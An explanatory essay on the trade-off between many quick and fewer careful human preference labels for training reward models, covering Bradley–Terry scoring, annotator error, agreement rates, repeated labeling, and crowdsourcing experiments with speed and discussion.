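# Many quick labels or fewer careful ones in human preference data

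## What a preference label is and what it costs

Companies that build large language models train them partly on human judgments, usually in the form of preference labels. A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt one person thought was better. People who are paid to give these labels are called annotators. Developers rely on these labels because nobody has written a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. Annotators' hours are limited, so a developer can use them for many quick labels or for fewer careful ones.

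de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people do this work. They hired 300 participants through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and gave each of them ten prompts with two answers apiece. The text on the screen was blurry until the annotator moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could follow what each person read. One prompt asked for interesting flavorings to mix with beef patties. One answer suggested, in a single sentence, a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other brought up mayonnaise and mustard, wandered off into the use of mayonnaise as a weapon, and offered further recipes. One annotator lingered over the line about the weapon and then chose the mayonnaise answer as the more helpful of the two.

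For training, that choice is the whole label. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight steps, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually reduce this to a plain "A over B" before training. Lambert also warns that "chosen" only means better than the alternative on the screen, and that both answers may be wrong.

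### From the label to the policy

A label about beef patties is of little use unless it also affects answers on other topics. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI achieved this with its InstructGPT models. Annotators first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. Annotators then ranked the model's own answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score predicting human preference. Finally, the language model, called the policy in this role, wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the policy to earn higher scores.

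The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists two advantages of learning a reward model first. The policy can train on material that nobody has judged, and researchers can test the reward model separately. However, a mistake in the labels can also spread to answers that no annotator saw. Ouyang and colleagues penalized the policy for drifting far from the starting model to guard against overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

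To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyze paired comparisons. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the scores of answers A and B. The probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning without the other answers' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, accordingly describes the reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device.

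Training looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices probable. For a chosen answer with score $r_w$ and a rejected one with score $r_l$, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

and the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the average of this quantity over the dataset.

Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives the teriyaki answer 1.2 and the mayonnaise answer 0.2. The predicted probability that an annotator picks mayonnaise is σ(−1), or about 27%. The annotator picked mayonnaise, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. A vote for teriyaki would have produced a loss of 0.31. The push on the scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the choice, which is 0.73 for the surprising label and 0.27 for the expected one. The surprising label therefore pushes about 2.7 times as hard, whether the annotator noticed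 something important or clicked the wrong button.

With many labels, these pushes balance out. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how training moves the predicted probabilities toward the win rates in the human data. If seven in ten annotators prefer A, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in A's favor.

### What an hour of annotation buys

The Prolific participants received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or 30 cents a label including the training. Expert labels cost much more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practicing lawyers compare pieces of legal work written by a language model, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those who came through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large firms, or about $4 and $32 per comparison. These values are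 imputed, since the firms' lawyers worked pro bono, but they suggest that a senior lawyer's label costs roughly a hundred times as much as a layperson's. Lambert estimates that a developer's smaller contract with a vendor costs around $500,000 over six weeks, and expects the developer to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems.

An extra hour at the lawyers' pace is enough for about 31 comparisons. If the developer used it to label 31 new pairs, the reward model would train on more prompts and more kinds of answers, and it might do better on requests unlike any in the old data. The developer could also get more comparisons from the hour by asking annotators to rank several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs are closely related, and when the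 researchers shuffled them into the dataset as separate comparisons, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking carry less information than 36 from different prompts, but a raw count of labels treats them as equal.

The same hour could instead go to more opinions on pairs that already have a label. Anthropic, the AI company that first collected the beef-patty data, had one annotator judge each pair. de Langis and colleagues took 1,000 of those pairs and had three people judge each one. At 30 cents a label, that costs 90 cents a pair, or $900 in total, which would have bought single labels on 3,000 pairs. The extra opinions provide a majority vote and some idea of which pairs people disagree about.

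The developer could instead spend the hour on care, meaning anything that makes one judgment better, such as more time, training, feedback, discussion with other annotators, or checking the facts in an answer. The hour would allow for ten pairs at six minutes each, or for an hour of training. Fact-checking improves only the label it is applied to, while training takes time upfront but can improve every label the person gives afterwards, so it is more worthwhile in a long project than in a short one. Care yields fewer labels, but each should carry more information. This trade-off can be expressed as an effective number of labels, meaning how many error-free labels would be worth as much as a given set of noisy ones.

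### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

How these purchases compare depends a great deal on why labels go wrong. A random error is a wrong label unrelated to the content of the answers. For example, a participant who is tired by the tenth pair might click the left-hand answer without reading. De Langis and colleagues randomized which answer appeared on the left, so such a click would be equally likely to pick the better or the worse answer. Over many such clicks, the mistakes tend to cancel out.

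A systematic error is a wrong label that many annotators give for the same reason. The standard example is favoring an answer because it is long. This may have happened with the beef patties, where the mayonnaise answer was longer, but one choice is not enough to tell.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A is better than B and random slips reverse 30% of the labels, the reward model scores A 0.85 higher. The gap is narrower than it should be, but the order is right, and more labels make it more certain. If A is better but 70% of annotators prefer B because it is longer, B scores 0.85 higher, and ten thousand labels make this wrong order more certain than a hundred would. A majority vote doesn't help, because the majority is wrong. Since length is visible in every answer, the reward model can also learn to favor longer answers on unrelated prompts.

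It is hard to measure how much people favor length for its own sake, mostly because longer answers often are better. Yang and colleagues had the language model write each piece of legal work at three intended quality levels, and the better versions tended to be longer. They then regenerated the weaker versions to reverse the length difference and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. About 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better version was associated with length. This estimate assumes that extra length helps the better version exactly as much as brevity hurts it. The researchers also decline to call the whole effect a bias, which seems right because a memo that covers the edge cases needs more words. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, human annotators tended to favor the longer answer when the length gap was moderate but the shorter one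 when it was very large.

Reward models may also rely on such features more than the annotators did. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training collection. Annotators had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. That alone doesn't prove an error, since lists can be useful. So the researchers also built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or vagueness. On these pairs, human choices had a slight negative correlation with the features (−0.12 on average), while the choices of a strong reward model had a clear positive one (+0.36). The reward model had apparently learned to favor these features from training data in which they appeared alongside other differences between the answers.

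All of this assumes that there is a correct label. Factual questions usually have one, but a comparison of poems may not, and two reasonable people can disagree without either making a mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on which comparisons are included and how the method combines them. Ouyang and colleagues likewise acknowledged that their procedure matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own annotators and researchers. Where people differ in taste, more careful labeling will not make them agree, and agreement may not be desirable.

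### Agreement is not accuracy

Developers rarely have correct answers to check labels against, so they tend to judge their data by the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. This rate means little unless it is compared with the rate that guessing would produce. Two people guessing at random will agree half the time when choosing between two answers, and a quarter of the time when picking the best of four. An agreement rate of 45% is therefore worse than guessing with two answers but well above it with four.

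Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced their training data. The labels in de Langis and colleagues' study matched Anthropic's original labels 59% of the time, nine points above chance. Some researchers prefer a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha among de Langis and colleagues' own annotators was 0.25, which corresponds to about 62% raw agreement when two options are equally popular.

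What agreement leaves open is whether people agree on the right answer. Suppose each annotator gives the wrong label with probability *e*, independently of the others; this probability is the flip rate. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$(1 - e)^2 + e^2$$

Setting this equal to 72.6% gives a flip rate of about 16% or about 84%. Only background knowledge rules out the higher rate, which would mean that OpenAI's annotators were wrong about five times out of six. The formula also fails if annotators share errors. A team that always picked the longer answer would agree 100% of the time, even when that answer was worse.

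Agreement rates can easily mislead. Ouyang and colleagues screened the annotators who produced their training data, but not a second group hired only to check the results. The unscreened group agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time. They may have been better judges, or they may only have judged alike. de Langis and colleagues found that annotators often stopped before the end of an answer, and that pairs who agreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57%). They take this as a sign that skimming need not harm quality, but two people who both stop halfway will both miss an error in the last line, and they may well agree.

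Comparing careful and quick labels therefore requires an outside standard, such as answers with known errors or new human judgments of the finished policy's outputs. Researchers can then ask, for any annotation budget, when an hour of careful labeling produces a better reward model than an hour of quick labeling.

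## One label per item or several in crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing researchers worked on this question before large language models existed. They paid people on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to label photographs, sentences or web pages, and had to decide how many people should label each item. In single labeling, researchers spend the whole budget on one label per item. In repeated labeling, several people label the same item and the researchers combine their answers, usually by majority vote. For preference data, an item is a prompt with its two answers. For the same budget, repeated labeling gives more accurate labels on fewer items, so comparing the two methods requires knowing how many extra labeled items would make up for a given loss in accuracy.

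### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose a developer wants to know whether worked examples make answers better. Among many pairs in which only one answer has an example, that answer is the better one 55% of the time, or 5 points more than an even split. Annotators who never made mistakes would record this lead in full. If the true lead is δ, annotators with flip rate *e* pick the answer with the example at a rate of

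$$(1-e)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\delta\right) + e\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\delta\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\,\delta$$

With a flip rate of 30%, the lead of 5 points shrinks to 2. The luck of the draw does not shrink with it. Near an even split, the share recorded from *n* labels typically strays from its long-run value by about 1/(2√n), whether or not the annotators make mistakes. The lead is therefore 2√n(1−2e)δ times as large as the chance variation. With *m* error-free labels it would be 2√m δ times as large. These are equal when

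$$m = n(1-2e)^2$$

If annotators have an error rate of e, the effective number of labels is the actual number multiplied by (1−2e)². A hundred labels from annotators who are right 70% of the time are worth 100 × 0.4², or 16 error-free ones. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, use a result from learning theory with the same factor. Apart from logarithmic terms, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1−2e)².

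The formula can also be used to estimate a label's worth from agreement rates. If two annotators err independently at rate *e* and agree at rate *a*, then (1−2e)² equals 2a − 1. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which would make each of their labels worth about 0.45 of an error-free one. For the Prolific participants who judged the beef-patty data, the figure is about a quarter. Both estimates may be too low because they count every difference of taste as a mistake, but they may also be much too high because they assume that annotators make mistakes independently.

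Noisy labels are worth even less when the two answers aren't tied. If error-free annotators would choose answer A 88% of the time, their votes would vary little, and random flips would make them vary much more. A hundred labels with a 30% flip rate are then worth about 7 error-free ones, compared with 16 at a tie.

### What a majority vote adds

Three annotators who are each right 70% of the time will all be right on 34.3% of items, and exactly two of them will be right on another 44.1%. Their majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula. If 2N + 1 annotators are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

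$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}\,(1-p)^i$$

where *i* counts the wrong votes.

A majority that is right 78.4% of the time has a flip rate of 21.6%, so it is worth 0.568², or about 0.32, of an error-free label. A single vote is worth 0.16, so the developer has paid for three votes and received the value of about two. If new items are free, the developer would have done better to buy single labels for three different items.

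Items may also cost money. If an item costs as much as *c* labels, single labeling costs 1 + *c* per item and a three-person vote costs 3 + *c*. The vote then saves money on items, and at 70% accuracy the two strategies break even when an item costs about as much as one label. The table shows the same calculation for other accuracy levels.

| Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a three-person majority | Value of the majority, in single labels | Item cost at which repetition breaks even, in labels |
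|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Lin and colleagues stopped collecting labels for an item as soon as two annotators agreed, since a third vote could no longer change the result. At 70% accuracy, the first two annotators agree 58% of the time, so the average item needs 2.42 labels instead of 3, with no change in the majority's accuracy. Repeated labeling now breaks even when an item costs only about 0.4 times as much as a label, but it still does worse than single labeling when items are free.

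The same calculation applies to careful labeling. A label from an annotator who is right 85% of the time is worth 0.49 of an error-free one, about 3.1 times as much as a label at 70% accuracy. Raising accuracy from 70% to 85% is therefore worthwhile if the careful label takes less than about three times as long. If each item costs as much as a quick label, the careful label can take about five times as long, because careful labeling uses fewer items. At triple the cost of a quick label, one careful judgment is much better value than three quick votes on the same pair, if care does raise accuracy that far.

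A majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. With three annotators who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the developer would do slightly better to use only the strongest annotator's labels. Sheng and colleagues worked through this case and found that voting helps only if the three are close enough in ability.

### When repetition has won

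Sheng and colleagues tested the strategies on 12 standard datasets. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and replaced the true labels in the rest with simulated ones that were correct with a chosen probability. They trained decision trees, models that sort items through a series of yes-or-no questions. When an item cost as much as three labels and the labels were 60% accurate, five votes per item beat single labeling on 11 datasets and tied on the other. The effective-number formula also predicts this advantage, since five votes double the total cost per item but give about 3.3 times as much information.

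The more surprising result came when items were free. On a dataset of mushroom descriptions, starting with 100 items and 60% accurate labels, extra votes on those items improved the decision tree more than new items did. With 50 items and 80% accurate labels, new items helped more. The formula cannot explain the first result because it assumes that the model averages errors out over many items.

A decision tree can make a special rule for a single odd item, so if that item has a wrong label, the tree learns the mistake. Lin and colleagues showed the effect with a total of 500 simulated labels, each 75% likely to be correct, on artificial data. Logistic regression and support vector machines, which in effect draw one smooth boundary, did best with one label per item. Decision trees and other flexible models did better with several labels per item.

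The researchers then trained logistic regression on 12 real datasets with simulated annotators who were right 55% of the time. Labeling each item several times helped on five of them, all with at least 100 features (measurements of each item). More features make even a simple model flexible enough to fit labeling mistakes.

In simulations by Lin and colleagues, repetition helped most when annotators were right about 65% to 75% of the time, though the researchers had expected it to help most when annotators were very poor. At 55% accuracy, a three-person vote is right only 57.5% of the time, and 500 labels from such annotators are worth about 5 error-free ones however the developer allocates them. Larger budgets also favored single labeling. With decision trees, it overtook repetition at around 60,000 labels when annotators were 75% accurate and at around 4,000 when they were 55% accurate.

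An experiment with language models and human labels favored one label per item over repeated labeling. The results above might suggest the opposite for preference data, since reward models are large neural networks and can memorize mistakes. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared two ways to use a budget of 12,000 annotations, either one label for each of 12,000 items or three labels for each of 4,000. They drew the labels from datasets in which several people had judged each item. The tasks were detecting offensive language, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, and finding the answer to a question in a news article. They trained up to three models on each task, from a simple one that ignores word order to a language model with 750 million parameters.

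Single labeling won in all 11 combinations of task and model. The table shows averages over the models for each task. It also includes a targeted strategy, explained below, and a model trained on 12,000 items with the datasets' best available labels.

| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabeled | 12,000 items, best available labels |
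|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Sentence inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

The gaps are small, and the question answering results varied by about 4.5 points between training runs, so that row proves little by itself. The last column is perhaps more informative, since it shows that replacing each item's single label with the best available one would have added at most 1.5 points. A developer would have gained little by correcting the single labels. However, the best labels were often majority votes, so any mistake that most annotators made would count as correct.

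Another common argument for repetition is that when several people label the same items, a developer can see who keeps disagreeing with the rest and trust that person less. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, found a way to do this with one label per item. They trained a model on the raw labels, estimated each annotator's reliability from how often their labels matched the model's predictions, and then retrained the model, giving less weight to labels from less reliable annotators. This works if each annotator has labeled enough items and the model has learned more from the good labels than from the bad.

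Khetan and colleagues used an upper limit on the model's error to conclude that one label per item is the best choice when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. Below that threshold, their proof does not favor single labeling, but collecting several labels per item is not necessarily better.

Single labeling also worked best in their experiments with much worse annotators. In one test, about a fifth of 100 simulated annotators always chose the correct one of ten categories for a picture and the rest guessed, so only about 28% of labels were right. One label per picture gave the best model with the new method, while an older method that relied on overlap between annotators improved as the number of labels per picture rose from one to five. Single labeling was also best with 1.2 million simulated labels on the ImageNet picture collection and 35,000 real annotations on the MS-COCO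 collection. A developer with many labels from each annotator therefore doesn't need several labels for every item to find the careless annotators, though a small overlapping sample is still useful for measuring agreement.

### Repeating only the doubtful labels

Repeated labeling works better when the developer chooses which labels to check than when the repeats are spread evenly over the items. Chen and colleagues labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model on them, and picked the 1,000 items with the largest loss, meaning those where the model gave the lowest probability to the existing label. They used their remaining 2,000 annotations to collect two more votes on each. This beat single labeling on average in all four tasks, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

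Such small gains could easily be due to chance, so the researchers also relabeled 1,000 items at random. With the middle-sized of their three models, random relabeling did worse than single labeling on every task, while targeted relabeling did slightly better. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels selected by loss differed from the best available label, which made two extra votes on each item worthwhile.

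Sheng and colleagues found that buying more labels for the items with the most evenly divided votes eventually did worse than giving every item the same number. With 60% accurate annotators, an item with 600 votes one way and 400 the other looks disputed, although its correct label is practically certain. When three such annotators agree, they are wrong about 23% of the time, but their item never gets more labels under this rule. The researchers got better results by calculating how likely the majority was to be wrong, given the number of votes, and combining this with the uncertainty of a trained model. Average accuracy over the 12 datasets was 79.5% with this method, compared with 73.7% when labels were spread evenly.

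*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) extended the choice to items that nobody had labeled yet. In each round, the method trains a model and gives every item a confidence score, which combines the model's prediction with any existing labels and gives more weight to annotators who tend to agree with others. The items with the lowest scores get one more label. An item with a single label gets another if the model confidently predicts a different one. Otherwise, it is often more useful to label a new item.

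They tested the method on sensor readings from a robot, with 500 labeled items, 1,500 unlabeled ones, and simulated annotators of varying accuracy. Allowing relabeling did at least as well as labeling only new items at every noise level, and its advantage grew with the noise. They concluded that relabeling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. That seems too strong for this experiment, because the strategy limited to new items also used a different rule for choosing them, which may explain some of the difference. And with only 1,500 unlabeled items, new items were much scarcer than they are for most developers of language models.

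### Which conditions hold for preference data

For most preference data, new items are easy to get, since a language model can write two more answers in seconds and a developer with many users has plenty of prompts. Relabeling an old item takes as much effort as labeling a new one, because each new annotator has to read both answers from the beginning. At the flip rate of about 16% implied by the InstructGPT agreement figure, a three-person majority is worth only about 1.6 single labels. A new item would have to cost more than two labels before the majority vote became the better use of the budget, so routine repetition looks like a poor choice. OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment also includes direct measurements of three-person majorities on preference labels.

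The exceptions to collecting one label per item are prompts that are expensive to write. A realistic legal problem might take a lawyer an hour to prepare but only two minutes to judge, so the developer should collect several opinions on it.

Annotator noise matters less to the choice between single and repeated labels when the labeling budget is large. An accuracy of 75% to 85% is moderate by crowdsourcing standards, and near 75%, repeated labels can help a flexible model with a small dataset. But preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons, and larger budgets favored single labels in the simulations.

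Targeted relabeling carries over well to preference data, since a reward model's loss measures the kind of surprise that Chen and colleagues used to pick out doubtful labels. But another vote is mostly wasted where people differ in taste. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, recommend setting the most ambiguous items aside when the budget is tight and the goal is to label as many items as possible correctly. A reward model may also have learned to favor long answers. Its loss will then be high where annotators rightly chose a short one, and the developer will pay to have good labels checked by people who may well overturn them.

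The case for repeated labels is strongest for test sets. Suppose one reward model picks the better answer 90% of the time and another 80%. Measured against labels with a 30% flip rate, they would score 66% and 62%, and a perfect reward model would score 70%. Adding more test items with the same flip rate makes these scores more precise but no closer to the models' true accuracy. A large test set with noisy labels is enough if the developer only wants to know which reward model is better and the errors are random. The developer needs accurate labels, or at least a good estimate of the flip rate, to know how good either model is.

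### Mistakes that annotators share

The effective-number formula and the formula for majority votes both depend on annotators making mistakes independently. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) state this assumption explicitly in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, a longer version of the 2008 study. The assumption held in the simulations because a computer flipped each label separately, but Sheng and colleagues warned that real annotators would probably make correlated errors.

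To see what correlation does, suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse answer is long and impressive, and only 10% of annotators choose the better one. On the other 80% of pairs, annotators are right 85% of the time. Overall, they are right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, but a three-person majority is right 75.7% of the time instead of 78.4%. Voting raises accuracy from 85% to 94% on the ordinary pairs and lowers it from 10% to about 3% on the misleading ones. Even with a thousand annotators per pair, the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

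The agreement rate would not reveal that these annotators share errors. Two of them agree on 76% of pairs, which would imply that each is about 86% accurate if their errors were independent, but their true accuracy is 70%.

Single labeling does not escape the problem. In the example about worked examples, let *b* be the amount by which a shared mistake shifts the annotators' choices. The share they record then tends toward

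$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\,\delta + b$$

More labels reduce the chance variation around this value but do not change *b*. If *b* is 5 points, it is as large as the typical chance variation at 100 labels, and with more labels it is the larger source of error.

The MS-COCO annotations show some evidence of shared mistakes. For each photograph, about nine real people marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in it. Khetan and colleagues used their method to combine all of these annotations and trained a model on the result. It scored 0.451 on a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, compared with 0.512 for a model trained on the dataset's final labels. If the nine people had made only occasional, independent mistakes, combining their annotations should have removed nearly all of them. Many people probably overlooked the same objects, though the experiment was not designed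 to test this.

Careful labels are also worth more when annotators share mistakes. If checking each claim made the annotators who are fooled by long answers as accurate on the misleading pairs as on the others, their overall accuracy would rise from 70% to 85%. By the effective-number formula, one careful label would then be worth about three quick ones. But no number of quick labels from the same annotators would correct the misleading pairs, so the developer should be willing to pay considerably more than that for a careful label.

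## Crowd workers who label in a second and crowd workers who discuss

A developer who pays extra for careful labels is counting on the extra time to correct the mistakes annotators share. Some crowdsourcing researchers have cut the time per label to a tenth of a second and corrected the mistakes afterwards, while others have had annotators argue about one item for several minutes. None of these experiments used preference labels, but they measure how a few seconds or minutes spent on a label affect its quality.

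### Labels in a tenth of a second

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna, Hata and colleagues thought annotators were slow mainly because platforms punish mistakes, for example by refusing to pay. They told their annotators to expect mistakes and made them work fast. Each annotator watched a stream of 100 images, each on screen for a tenth of a second, and pressed the spacebar whenever a dog appeared.

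Annotators pressed the key after the dog had left the screen. In a test with 1,000 people, the keypress came an average of 378 milliseconds after the right image appeared, so it usually landed three or four images too late. The algorithm therefore treated each keypress as evidence about several earlier images, weighted by a bell curve centered on the typical delay. One keypress wasn't enough to tell a dog from the cat shown just before it, but every annotator saw the images in a different random order, so the dog had different neighbors each time. When the algorithm added up the evidence from five annotators, the dog stood out. The algorithm then labeled every image whose total passed a chosen threshold.

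The researchers compared this with the usual method, in which three annotators label each item at their own pace and the majority decides. In the table, precision is the share of items labeled "yes" that are truly "yes", and recall is the share of true "yes" items that the method finds. The image row averages three searches, for dogs, people riding motorcycles and people eating breakfast.

| Task | Seconds per label, own pace | Seconds per label, fast | Precision, own pace and fast | Recall, own pace and fast | Speedup |
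|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.81 | 10.2 |
| Positive tweets | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.84 | 10.2 |
| Synonyms | 6.23 | 0.6 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.86 | 6.2 |
| Topics of articles | 14.33 | 2.0 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.81 | 10.8 |

The speedup is measured in total viewing time. Five fast annotators together spend 0.5 seconds on an image, while three self-paced annotators together spend 5.1 seconds. The article task needed only two fast annotators. Precision hardly changed, but the fast method missed more. Many of the misses seem to have been random, because using ten fast annotators per image raised recall to 0.96, matching the self-paced method. This was still about five times as fast.

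However, the tenfold saving applies only to viewing time. Krishna and colleagues paid $0.17 for a stream of 100 images and put the wage at $6 an hour, which implies about 102 seconds of work for ten seconds of images. The other 92 seconds or so presumably went on instructions, the countdown and loading. At that rate, five fast annotators take 5.1 paid seconds per image, the same as the labeling time of three self-paced ones. Longer streams would spread the overhead over more images.

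The method also depends on people recognizing the target at a glance. When annotators had to press the key for images *without* a dog, recall fell from 0.94 to 0.31. People notice a dog quickly, but they have to search the whole picture to confirm that there isn't one. Slowing the stream to half a second per image raised recall to 0.90 but cut the speedup to about twofold.

Some of the misses were also systematic. About 72% of the missed images were unusual examples of their category, and the researchers warn that a dataset built this way would contain many labradors and few otterhounds.

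Developers probably could not use such streams for preference labels. When each image was shown for a tenth of a second, recall dropped once more than 35% of images required a keypress. Annotators who pressed a key whenever the left-hand answer was better would have to press it for about half of randomly ordered pairs. Chatbot answers are also far too long to read at this speed. Even with two seconds for a 105-word article, annotators would have had to read over 3,000 words a minute, so they were presumably spotting telltale words rather than reading. Someone who judged two chatbot answers this way would notice which was longer and which had a list, but would probably miss a false claim in the third paragraph.

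At ordinary speeds, a few seconds more or less may not affect label quality much. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three annotators who labeled the sentiment of tweets. Their median time per label fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and they spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disputed. The paper concludes that speed and quality changed independently. But it measures quality by agreement, and in the later batches the annotators also gave the same label in longer runs and disagreed more often over negative and neutral tweets. Their attention may have waned, or the later tweets may have been different.

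### One counterargument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked annotators to decide whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place, which is harder than it looks. Under the official rules, holding national office counts as having lived in the country, but working in a city does not count as having lived there. Annotators also may not use outside knowledge. One sentence mentioned the United States, Bush and "his secretary of state". An annotator who knew the rules could infer that Bush held national office there and answer yes.

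In MicroTalk, an annotator completes training questions and then answers yes or no. The first person to give each answer also writes a short argument for it. Anyone who later gives the opposite answer reads that argument and can switch. Answering, arguing and reconsidering each paid 5 cents.

In an experiment on ten difficult sentences, 51 annotators who only answered were right 59% of the time. Another 116, who also wrote down a reason for each answer and then reconsidered it after reading a counterargument, were right 71% of the time. This second group was already right 66% of the time before seeing a counterargument, so writing down a reason may have helped them at least as much as reading someone else's. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the longer task had attracted or kept better annotators.

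Together, the three steps cost 15 cents instead of 5. By the effective-number formula, a label at 71% accuracy is worth about 5.4 labels at 59%, so the longer task is worth triple the price even if all the mistakes are random. This holds only for hard items. If annotators are already right 95% of the time, raising their accuracy to 97% makes each label worth only about 9% more.

### Live discussion

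Annotators who read a written counterargument cannot ask its writer what it means, so Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, had annotators discuss the same task in a live chat. The annotators first learned the rules, passed a quiz and practiced telling good arguments from bad ones. They then answered every question alone and gave a reason. The system paired people who had given opposite answers and opened a chat with both reasons at the top. Either person could end the chat if they had agreed or saw no prospect of agreeing. They could then discuss the question with other opponents, but only once with each. The researchers gave each rule a short name, such as "NonCountry", because arguments in earlier trials had worked better when they cited the rules.

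Discussion raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in the researchers' own version of MicroTalk, where annotators only read a counterargument.

A second task was a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers per question. In a training example, annotators had to choose a word related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", because "business" and "knot" each fit a forbidden clue. Accuracy among 12 annotators rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The study had no comparison group. The researchers had also picked puzzles whose answers expert testers all accepted, which is close to the ideal case for discussion.

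A discussion of the "lived in" task took an annotator 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds to read a counterargument and reconsider. The table combines these times with the number of discussions or counterarguments each annotator had and the number of questions they answered. It leaves out the time spent on training and on writing first reasons.

| Method | Task | Gain in accuracy, in points | Extra minutes per annotator per question | Points gained per extra minute |
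|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a counterargument | Lived in | 6.8 | 0.17 | 41 |
| Live discussion | Lived in | 16.7 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Live discussion | Word puzzle | 32.1 | 1.9 | 17 |

Reading a counterargument improves accuracy about nine times as much per minute as discussion does, but annotators can't gain another ten points by reading it again. Annotators also spent much of the discussion time waiting for the other person to type. Chen and colleagues expect that letting people reply at different times would be much cheaper, but they did not test this.

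If discussion taught annotators the task, a developer could spread its cost over all their later labels. Annotators working alone on new questions were right 73.9% of the time after discussions and 66.7% without any, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, likewise found that discussion improved the work being discussed but had little effect on people's later work alone.

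### More discussion or more votes

Drapeau and colleagues tested whether the same money would be better spent on more independent votes. They collected answers from 37 annotators who used MicroTalk and 68 who only answered, then simulated each method's accuracy at different budgets. At 40 cents per sentence, enough for eight plain votes, voting was right on 64% of 20 difficult sentences and MicroTalk on 77%. With larger budgets, MicroTalk reached 84%, while voting never got past 65%, even with a method that gave more weight to reliable annotators. Additional votes stopped helping after three or four people because most annotators made the same mistake.

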